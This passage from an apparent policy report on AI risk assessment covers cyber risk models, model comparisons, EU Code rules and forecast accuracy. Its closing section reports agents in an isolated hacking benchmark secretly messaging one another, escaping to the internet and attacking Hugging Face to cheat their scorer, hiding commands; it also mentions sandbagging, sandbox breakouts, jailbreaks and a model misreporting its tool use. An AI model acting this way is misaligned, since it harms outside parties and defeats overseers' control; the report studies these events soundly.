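The systematic search could identify the worst scenarios, and a detailed risk model could then estimate their risk. The workshop paper, co-written by Wisakanto and SaferAI researchers, suggests that both scenario-based and probabilistic risk models could build on that search.

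There is still no agreed way to do any of this. The workshop paper finds no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, the standard the EU Code sets. The open questions include how to structure a risk model, whether to use one or several, how many kinds of harm to cover, how finely to divide them, and how to collect experts' judgments.

### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying average probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when the same cause affects several steps. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and have an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, while the other half are unskilled and have a 20% chance. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives about 3%. But a skilled gang completes all five steps 33% of the time and an unskilled one almost never does, so the true average is about 16%, roughly five times as high.

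SaferAI handles this by asking experts for the probability of each step *given that the previous step succeeded*. This gives the right total if the experts do it correctly. By the fifth step, nearly all the gangs still in the attack are skilled, so the expert should say about 80% instead of 50%. But people may find it hard to adjust for this in their heads, especially when the available statistics describe average companies and attackers.

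The experts' task is even harder when an attack uses the same tactic several times. A gang may need to move between machines at many points, and each success can make the next one easier. In the cyber study, experts give a single probability that covers all these attempts, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the estimates worse.

The method leaves out some connections between the four factors. For example, more people will probably attempt attacks if AI makes them more likely to succeed, but the estimates don't reflect this. Murray and colleagues also point out that all the estimates assume the benchmark scores are accurate. If testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately did badly, every scenario would understate the risk, and averaging across scenarios wouldn't correct the error.

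### Defenders and safeguards

The cyber study assumes that defenders don't react to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that later versions could include new defenses. But hospitals can use AI to find their own security flaws, which could reduce the harm substantially. In the worked example, if better defenses cut the chance of success from 8% to 4%, the expected harm would fall from $63 million to about $32 million. That is still above the baseline, because gangs attack more often.

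Attackers will also respond to new defenses. For instance, the ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and lock its victims' files but increasingly only steals them. A risk model that requires both steps would assign such attacks a probability of zero, so both the probabilities and the list of steps need regular updates.

The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model. This is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but it overstates the danger of a model with working safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get around the safeguards. In the worked example, that factor should apply only to the extra $43 million, because a gang that can't use the model can still attack without it.

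The size of this factor could easily change a regulator's decision. If the safeguards stopped nine out of ten gangs, the expected harm would be roughly $24 million, not far above the baseline. But a gang that got past them might share the method with others, so the regulator would also need an estimate of how long the safeguards would remain effective.

### Exact numbers and rare disasters

Nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as $63 million. The baseline for ransom attacks on smaller businesses multiplies nine uncertain probabilities. If each were 10% too high, the estimated chance of success would be about 2.4 times the true value.

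Murray and colleagues reply that people can at least dispute a published number and check it later. They add that quantitative methods in aviation and nuclear power took decades to mature.

This is a good argument for publishing the calculations, but a weaker one for basing a decision on the result. As a compromise, regulators could look for conclusions that hold across the whole plausible range. If a safeguard prevents more harm than it costs under nearly every expert's estimates, a regulator doesn't need to know whether the harm is $30 million or $100 million. If the conclusion changes within the range, the calculation at least shows which number to investigate next.

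Reporting a range doesn't fully solve the problem. The ranges in SaferAI's method describe uncertainty about the *average* loss, so they don't show whether that average comes from frequent small losses or a rare disaster.

The method probably also underestimates the average when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, because people find such events hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend a separate risk model for extreme events. The chance that losses exceed a certain amount, such as $1 billion, may be more useful to decision-makers than the average.

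### Harms nobody has imagined

Leaving out scenarios tends to make a total too low. If the estimates for the nine cyberattacks were accurate and didn't overlap, their sum would be a lower bound on the harm from all AI-assisted cyberattacks. But a regulator can't rely on that bound, since some of the estimates may be too high. The same criminals may also be involved in more than one scenario. A gang that switches from phishing to ransom attacks adds to the harm from ransom attacks but reduces the harm from phishing.

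Companies could reduce the gap by making longer lists, but most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). SaferAI also favors attacks that were common in the past, so it is less likely to include new kinds, such as an AI agent acting on its own against a target that criminals have never bothered with. Murray and colleagues think such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but this is a guess, because they haven't modeled them.

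*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can't assign probabilities to the last group because they can't list what is in it. The paper therefore proposes a regular process for imagining more of them.

The idea comes from US terrorism insurance. In 2024 a government program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive cesium in the car, the wind speed and direction, and the neighborhoods where the cesium would land. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted business and the claims from injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

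For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories about possible disasters. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, would then judge how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine these estimates, and the writers would use the underwriters' comments to improve the stories and write new ones.

Carpenter and colleagues start with a standard insurance formula that adds up the losses from events that happen at random times. In its simplest form, the formula multiplies the number of events expected per year by the average loss from each to give the expected loss per year. If underwriters thought an imagined attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $10 billion, it would add $50 million a year to the estimate, raising the total in the worked example from $63 million to $113 million.

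The process could also lower an estimate. A vague fear that AI will "take down the power grid" is hard to rule out, but the writers of a detailed story have to explain how the attacker gets in, why the operators fail to respond and why the power stays off. Underwriters may find one of these steps very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the underwriters independent of the writers, which also makes them less likely to be persuaded by a vivid story.

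Each detail added to a scenario makes that exact scenario less likely. An attack on a particular hospital on a particular Tuesday, for example, has almost no chance of happening. The underwriters therefore need to estimate the probability of all attacks that work in roughly the same way, and they may disagree about which attacks to include.

The evidence for the proposal so far is a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions about its costs, it would produce better estimates than past events alone. Underwriters usually work from long records of losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes, so their first estimates could be as uncertain as those of SaferAI's experts. The process also can't measure how many dangers are missing from the list, because ten new stories in a row that barely change the total could mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the writers have run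 out of ideas.

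## How can two models be compared, and when is one judged safe enough?

Estimates of harm can be wrong by a factor of ten and still help a regulator compare two AI models, because many of the errors affect both estimates. If a risk model includes twice as many criminal gangs as exist, it doubles the expected harm from each AI model. A regulator could be fairly confident that one is riskier than the other without knowing how risky either is. But this only works if the testers treated the two AI models alike.

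### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose the company in the running example reports that its hacking model solved 40% of a benchmark, and a competitor reports 60% for its own. The two models could still be equally capable, because the competitor may have allowed its model five attempts per task instead of one, ten times as many tokens, or a network-scanning tool.

The companies may also have treated refusals differently. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20, its score is 40% when refusals count as failures and 60% when they count as successes. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. This is the cautious choice, but a regulator could easily rank models wrongly by comparing that score with one from a company that counted refusals as failures.

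Giving two models an equal computing budget requires a rule for counting tokens. An agent rereads much of its own history at every step, so a plain count would mostly measure repetition. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, therefore uses "weighted" tokens in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts as 23% of a token, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 15 million, of which 1 million are distinct, uses 930,000 weighted tokens, just under CAISI's limit of 1 million for its hacking challenges.

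The same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models, though. The practice attack that cost Britain's AI Security Institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

To compare what the models could do, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models. To compare how easily people could misuse them, it tested the public versions with their safeguards on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a user who had downloaded the model would. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that asked for working attacks without stating a criminal purpose.

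Such results make an open model look safer than it is. CAISI didn't test versions with the trained refusals removed, so its safeguard tests measure only what a user could get the model to do by rewording requests.

### A government comparison of named models

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model that anyone can download, with leading American models. It committed to nine benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion. The benchmarks covered five fields, and two weren't public. All the models used the same simple agent program and token limits. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

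The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The mathematics row is an average of three contests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
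| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics contests | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI computes the overall rating using item response theory, a method for scoring exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped curve described earlier. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of success on the same task. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

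By this measure, DeepSeek was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report made the model look about as capable as models that were only two months old.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that most of the gap comes from three benchmarks, and the table supports this. DeepSeek is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Of the other six benchmarks, it is ahead on four and at most five points behind on two. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and two of the three benchmarks are the only ones in their fields, so the three would carry half the weight if only these nine were counted. CAISI also ran DeepSeek on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest.

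This makes the figure of eight months fragile, but not necessarily wrong. The models all score above 90% on the mathematics contests, so those contests can't separate them well, and harder tests should count for more in a ranking. A more serious problem, common to single indexes, is that the rating implies Opus 4.6 should beat DeepSeek at everything, including mathematics, where Opus 4.6 does worse. A regulator worried about hospitals being hacked should look at the hacking score and largely ignore the overall rating.

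Brand and Lambert also object to the simple agent program, because companies train their models to work with more elaborate ones. They note that such benchmarks make translating a program into another language look beyond current models, though developers had recently translated a large project called Bun, changing a million lines. Giving every model the same simple program is a reasonable way to rank them, but it may hide what each can do at its best, so testers judging danger should give each model the best setup an attacker could build. The two critics disagree about the result, with Brand thinking open models are close behind and Lambert thinking the gap is wider.

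Other groups find smaller gaps. Epoch AI (2026) finds an average lag of four months since January, though it compares open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. In the British institute's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on a practice network. Defenders can use such figures to judge how long they have before models with today's best hacking skills can be downloaded, but the figures are little help in predicting how much damage will follow.

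Comparisons can also come too late. In Just Security, a writer who led AI diplomacy at the State Department calls US testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. The writer recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government.

The two institutes moved faster in July, publishing their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step practice attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once. But its overall hacking rating was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so mixing scores from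 different reports is risky even when the same institute produced them.

Most of these numbers compare capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 covered part of this, including whether text hidden in an email could hijack the model, but they did not test whether the model tends to cheat or overstep its instructions.

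### Profiles, cards and grades

Two proposals from 2023 would have made comparisons easier by standardizing how risks were documented. A risk profile described an AI system under fixed headings, such as misuse, security and bias, so that a buyer could read two profiles side by side. A risk card described a single risk, including who might be hurt, the conditions needed for the harm to occur, and sample prompts that could trigger it. Both formats made missing topics easier to notice, but two companies could still fill in the same heading using completely different tests.

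A graded benchmark also standardizes the test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark of the same name, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, as the first comprehensive industry standard of its kind. Testers give an AI system a set of prompts, some of them private, designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable behavior in 12 hazard categories. A group of AI models judges the answers, and the system receives a grade for each hazard and an overall grade.

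The grades are mostly relative to a reference system. According to MLCommons, no system has earned "Excellent," and the three graded "Very Good" in a recent round did only somewhat better than the reference. This can mislead a buyer, who might reasonably read "Very Good" as "safe." If the reference answered 4% of dangerous prompts badly and a better system 3%, the better system would still give 30,000 bad answers to a million such prompts. An unchanged system's grade could also fall if MLCommons adopted a safer reference.

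AI judges add another source of error. MLCommons has published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and 35 of 39 systems earned lower grades under attack. MLCommons reports that the draft's automatic judge has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe answers that it misjudges, then for a system that gives 50 unsafe answers in 1,000, the judge would flag about 41 of them and 282 safe ones, or 32% of all answers. For a system that gives twice as many unsafe answers, it would flag 35%, so unless MLCommons corrects for these errors, the two systems would look almost equally safe.

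Company risk reports contain much more detail than a grade, but they are harder to compare. Campos (2025) points out in *The EU Code of Practice* that companies have picked different risks to cover, with some including persuasion or hacking and others not. The EU Code makes four risks compulsory, which should narrow that difference. The reports still differ in their tests, their budgets, how they count refusals, and what they mean by words like "low." Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of these choices and require each company to state what it chose for each one. A regulator could then see which scores can't be compared, although the differences would remain.

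### The EU's rule for similar models

Under the EU Code, independent outsiders normally have to evaluate a model before release. A company can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The company then also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may not have to publish summaries of its framework and report.

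The aim is to avoid repeating work. Campos gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company has shown that the large model is safe, testing the other two as thoroughly would add little, provided they have the same safeguards.

Under the European Commission's text, the reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before July 2025, when the Commission published the chapter. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

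- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The company must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

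These conditions are sensible for a smaller model from the same family, but similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of similar safety. If two models each solve 12 of 40 hacking tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 percentage points. Models can also score alike on one test and differently on another. In CAISI's July report, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Claude Mythos Preview 66% on the capture-the-flag benchmark, but on building working attacks GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

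The benchmarks also measure capabilities, but a less capable model can have worse tendencies. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out more often than any of the newer models. The Code's third condition covers tendencies, but only differences that the company knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect. The rule excuses the company from hiring outside evaluators, who might have discovered other differences.

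A reference model sold before July 2025 may never have had the kind of assessment the Code now requires. The Code also doesn't clearly prevent a company from using each new model as the reference for the next. Five "minor" increases of three points each would then add up to 15 points without any outside evaluation. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to compare every exempted model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

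### Four ways to draw the line

A comparison can show that the hacking model is more dangerous than its predecessor. To decide whether it is too dangerous to sell, a regulator also needs a rule about how much danger is acceptable.

One option is a capability tier, which most company frameworks use. For example, a rule might allow general sale of a model as long as it solves fewer than half the tasks in a hacking benchmark.

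Another approach is to limit the probability of a given harm. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a chance of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. For a type of aircraft that flies 10 million hours a year, this allows one such accident from a given failure every hundred years. The same limit per query would allow about three disasters a day from an AI service that answers 3 billion queries a day, so for AI a limit per year makes more sense.

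A regulator could instead limit the increase over existing risk, often called marginal risk, which leaves out harm that criminals would have caused anyway.

The last option is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the hacking model, the company might argue that identity checks keep out most criminals, that filters stop most of the rest, and that staff can close an abusive account within an hour. It would attach test results to each claim, and reviewers would look for the weakest claim.

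The table applies all four to the hacking model, with invented numbers. The harm is an attack that costs at least $1 billion.

| Rule | Limit | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | Solves less than 50% of a hacking benchmark | Solves 42% | Acceptable |
| Probability of harm | 0.1% chance a year that criminals use the model in such an attack | 0.3% | Not acceptable |
| Increase over existing risk | 0.1 percentage points a year | 0.05 points, since five in six of these attacks would happen anyway with a rival model | Acceptable |
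| Safety case | Reviewers accept every step of the argument | The filters miss requests split between several accounts | Acceptable for customers with checked identities, not for the public |

None of these verdicts is a mistake, because the rules measure different things. The tier is the easiest to check, but it doesn't account for how many people use the model. If the company cut its price and ten times as many gangs signed up, the model would stay in the same tier.

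The probability limit is closest to what the public presumably cares about. But if an estimate of 0.3% could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3%, and the verdict could easily change. Nobody has records for AI models like the decades of data on part failures that aviation engineers can use to support their estimates.

The marginal rule depends on a guess about what criminals would otherwise have done, and it treats each company separately. Ten companies that each added 0.05 percentage points would together add 0.5, five times what the rule allows any one company.

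The safety case is the only one of the four that leads directly to conditions on release. It also requires the company to write down assumptions that others can challenge. Its weakness is that the company chooses the argument and most of the evidence, and a well-written case can persuade reviewers who don't notice that a step is missing.

Regulators can combine the rules. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) proposes using a capability threshold to decide which models need expensive safety tests. He would also test models intended for high-risk uses, because a model with modest general scores can still be dangerous. Considering intended use helps with a model built for hospitals, but less with a downloadable model that has no specific intended use.

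### Does a model have a risk of its own?

A more basic objection, from the sociotechnical view, is that harm comes from a whole deployment, so risk can't be assigned to a model alone. A deployment includes the model, its users, its tools, the people who supervise it and the people it affects. For example, a bank's security team might run the hacking model on the bank's own network, with an employee approving every action, while a website sells the same model to anonymous customers. The risks in these two deployments would differ so much that a single rating for both would be close to meaningless.

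The EU Code partly accounts for this. Its list of possible sources of risk includes how a company releases a model, how many people use it, how closely people supervise it, and how vulnerable its surroundings are. But the Code places its duties on the company that makes the model, which may know little about how a hospital or a bank will use it.

The usual reply is that some capabilities matter in nearly any deployment. A model that can break into company networks without help is dangerous wherever a criminal can use it, and a regulator can't inspect every place where it might run. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the government tests, and Moonshot AI had announced it would publish the weights within days, which would let criminals choose how to deploy the model.

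The reply is much weaker for harms that depend on the setting, such as bad medical advice or unfair decisions about benefits. It is also somewhat weaker when a company keeps the weights, because the company can then limit who uses the model and with which tools. A regulator could then approve the bank's deployment and reject the website's. Once the weights are public, the regulator has to judge the model by the worst use its capabilities allow.

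## Have assessments matched what happened after release?

A regulator could trust a risk estimate more if earlier estimates made the same way had turned out right. This is hard to check for AI models. In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes people build risk models to anticipate haven't happened. Nobody can confirm such estimates without outcomes to compare them with, and people make these estimates to avoid those outcomes.

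Several years without a major attack would be only weak evidence that a low risk estimate was correct. Suppose the company in the running example estimates a 1% chance per year of a billion-dollar attack with its hacking model. If that is right, there is a 90% chance of no such attack in ten years. If the true chance is 5% a year, there is still a 60% chance of none, so ten years without an attack couldn't rule out that the company had underestimated the risk fivefold.

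Safeguards make the outcome even harder to interpret. Suppose a regulator responds to a worrying assessment by restricting sales of the model to customers whose identity the company has checked, and no attack follows. Either the restriction worked or the model was never that dangerous. To find out which, somebody would have to release the model without the restriction.

Records of attacks rarely show what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software flaws typically omit AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Companies may also publicize their successes but not their failures. And as criminals come to use AI routinely, it gets harder to find attacks that didn't involve AI to use as a baseline.

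### Partial checks

Backtesting means checking a method's predictions against events that have already happened. Insurers can backtest flood models because they have long records of floods. For AI, the best candidates are common crimes such as ransom attacks, but even there a match can be misleading. The earlier worked example predicted about 29 successful attacks on hospitals a year once gangs had the hacking model (60 gangs × 6 attempts × 8%). Hospitals could later report 29 even if there were only 30 gangs, each twice as successful as expected. A safeguard designed for 60 less successful gangs could then be the wrong one.

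Predictions of damage are harder to backtest than predictions of the number of attacks, because estimates of losses vary widely between sources. If the average loss is $2 million in one source and $6 million in another, a prediction of $2 million would match the first but be only a third of the second.

Researchers could also check one part of a risk model against a trial. In the worked example, the AI model raises a gang's chance of getting into a network from 50% to 80%. If this assumption is right for the volunteers in an uplift trial with 100 people in each group, the trial would show a difference of about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That is enough to reject the hypothesis of no effect, but not to distinguish a gain of 25 points from one of 35. Jackson and colleagues recommend making the comparison before adding the trial's results to the risk model,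 because a risk model will naturally fit data already built into it. The trial also can't show how many gangs exist or whether they behave like the volunteers.

Sensitivity analysis needs no new data. Analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. In the worked example, the expected harm is $63 million a year. If the damage from each attack is between $2 million and $2.4 million, the expected harm ranges from $58 million to $69 million. If the number of gangs is between 20 and 120, it ranges from $21 million to $127 million. The regulator should therefore spend money on counting gangs before refining the estimate of damage.

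Analysts can also check whether different experts' estimates rank the factors in the same order of importance, or whether the same safeguard comes out best in several separately built risk models. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. It shows that a conclusion doesn't depend on one person's guesses, but not that the conclusion is true, because the experts and risk models may all leave out the same route to harm.

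It helps to write down what a risk model assumes and watch for signs that an assumption has failed. For example, an analyst might assume that AI agents in separate tests can't communicate. Jackson and colleagues want such signs to trigger an update before the next scheduled one.

### A nuclear forecast after fifty years

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which made fault trees and event trees prominent, estimated that a nuclear reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total, so the study's estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown in that time.

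One accident can't establish a rate, but later ones also suggest that the study's estimate was too low. A reactor at Chernobyl melted down in 1986, and three at Fukushima did in 2011. By then, the world's power reactors had run for around 14,500 reactor-years. Including the earlier accident, there had been five meltdowns, or about 1 per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the study's figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Fukushima's three meltdowns also had the same cause, a tsunami. If they count as one event, the rate is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, still four times the study's figure.

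The study was much more accurate about *how* a meltdown would happen. It found that small leaks, failed equipment and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which safety rules of the time focused on. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study also predicted that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, and Three Mile Island released little radiation.

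The study's worst mistake was overconfidence. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before the accident.

This record supports using risk models to find weak points more than using them to certify that a danger is below some small number. AI models are harder to assess than reactors. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, as engineers can for a reactor. Companies also replace AI models within months, while reactors of the same design run for decades, so there is little time to build up a record for any one model.

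### Forecasts of everyday misbehavior

Common, minor failures are much easier to check, because they happen often enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts made from OpenAI's existing conversations with what its new models then did in real use. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

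To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, researchers take real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The new model is much less likely to recognize these conversations as a test than it is with ordinary test prompts. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. If 5 in 100,000 replies contain one kind, the forecast is that it will occur at the same rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader examines real conversations with it to see whether the forecast was right.

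The forecasts covered three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across the 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming that each rate would stay the same would probably also have produced a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it was no better overall. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

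A regulator would still have reason to prefer the simulation, because a forecast of no change gives no warning when a rate is about to change. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time across all three releases. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that had previously caused trouble. For the kinds of misbehavior those tests cover, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. A high score on hard prompts may therefore be a poor guide to whether users will see more or fewer failures.

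The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They calculate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but they made the calculation afterwards, and the next release could expose a different flaw.

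The study also has limits that better engineering won't remove. It used the same grader for the forecast and the measured rate, so both would miss any kind of misbehavior the grader can't recognize, and they would still agree. The main comparison left out business customers, users of OpenAI's coding agent, and developers who connect their own software to the model, all of whom probably give models more powerful tools. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulation, like any clean test, can miss very rare failures.

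Researchers have begun to simulate agents by having another AI model imitate the tools the agents use. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, an AI judge saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. At first, it was rarely fooled. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

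It is hard to build a track record for such forecasts. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its method may never find out how accurate any version was unless it keeps the old version running long enough to check it.

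These studies count bad replies, but a regulator would also like to know whether models with better safety scores are involved in fewer real incidents. That comparison needs records of how many people used each model and what they used it for. For example, a model with 6 known incidents has a lower incident rate than a model with 3 if it has three times as many users. With so few incidents, chance could also easily explain the difference, so for now individual incidents are more informative than a statistical comparison.

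### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved two models, and OpenAI had already published assessments of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, OpenAI said the model did not reach "Critical," the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete attack by itself. OpenAI added that such thresholds can't capture every way a model might be used or combined with other tools.

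The system card of 9 July repeated that Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without help. It also reported that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though the rates were low.

The attack was already developing when OpenAI published the card. On 8 July the company had started a round of ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to trick the program that scored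 them. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

The incident doesn't clearly refute the assessment of Sol, because an unreleased research model that the system card doesn't cover carried out most of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes that model as comparable in scale to Sol. The agents also used passwords and keys that people had accidentally left on the internet, so it is debatable whether the target was well defended. Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest practice network, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim about what Sol could do alone.

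METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran risky experiments that might make them fail their own task but would inform the others. Testing one agent at a time measures the wrong thing if the danger comes from hundreds of agents that share tools and discoveries.

A low rate of misbehavior is also harder to interpret when agents cooperate, because one agent's discovery can make the next agent's misbehavior more likely. A formula that treats every run as independent doesn't allow for this. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, for instance, the 700 attackers would be just over 2% of them, a rate that might look tolerable in a test of single agents.

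OpenAI was right to warn about unrequested actions, but its warning gave readers little reason to expect anything on this scale. A test by METR (2026) before release gave a clearer sign. METR tried to estimate the longest software tasks Sol could complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate, 71 hours, had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years. Because METR was trying to measure capability, it set the cheating attempts aside. In hindsight, the cheating was more relevant than the estimate to what happened in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat.

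The best warnings came from OpenAI's own systems. In May, agents in training left one another notes in the package store and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to exchange messages. The staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the store after finding that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company resumed hacking tests two days later. It acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for security incidents hadn't realized how important the messages between agents were.

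OpenAI's system card lists six points as most important, and none of them is about these events. A regulator trying to predict the break-in would have learned more from the incident logs than from the benchmark scores, and could reasonably ask for both.

The case can't show whether the released version of Sol was safe, because the agents ran without its safeguards. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the attack, which is plausible but hypothetical. The evidence about what happened is also incomplete. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and didn't cover the events in May. The agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

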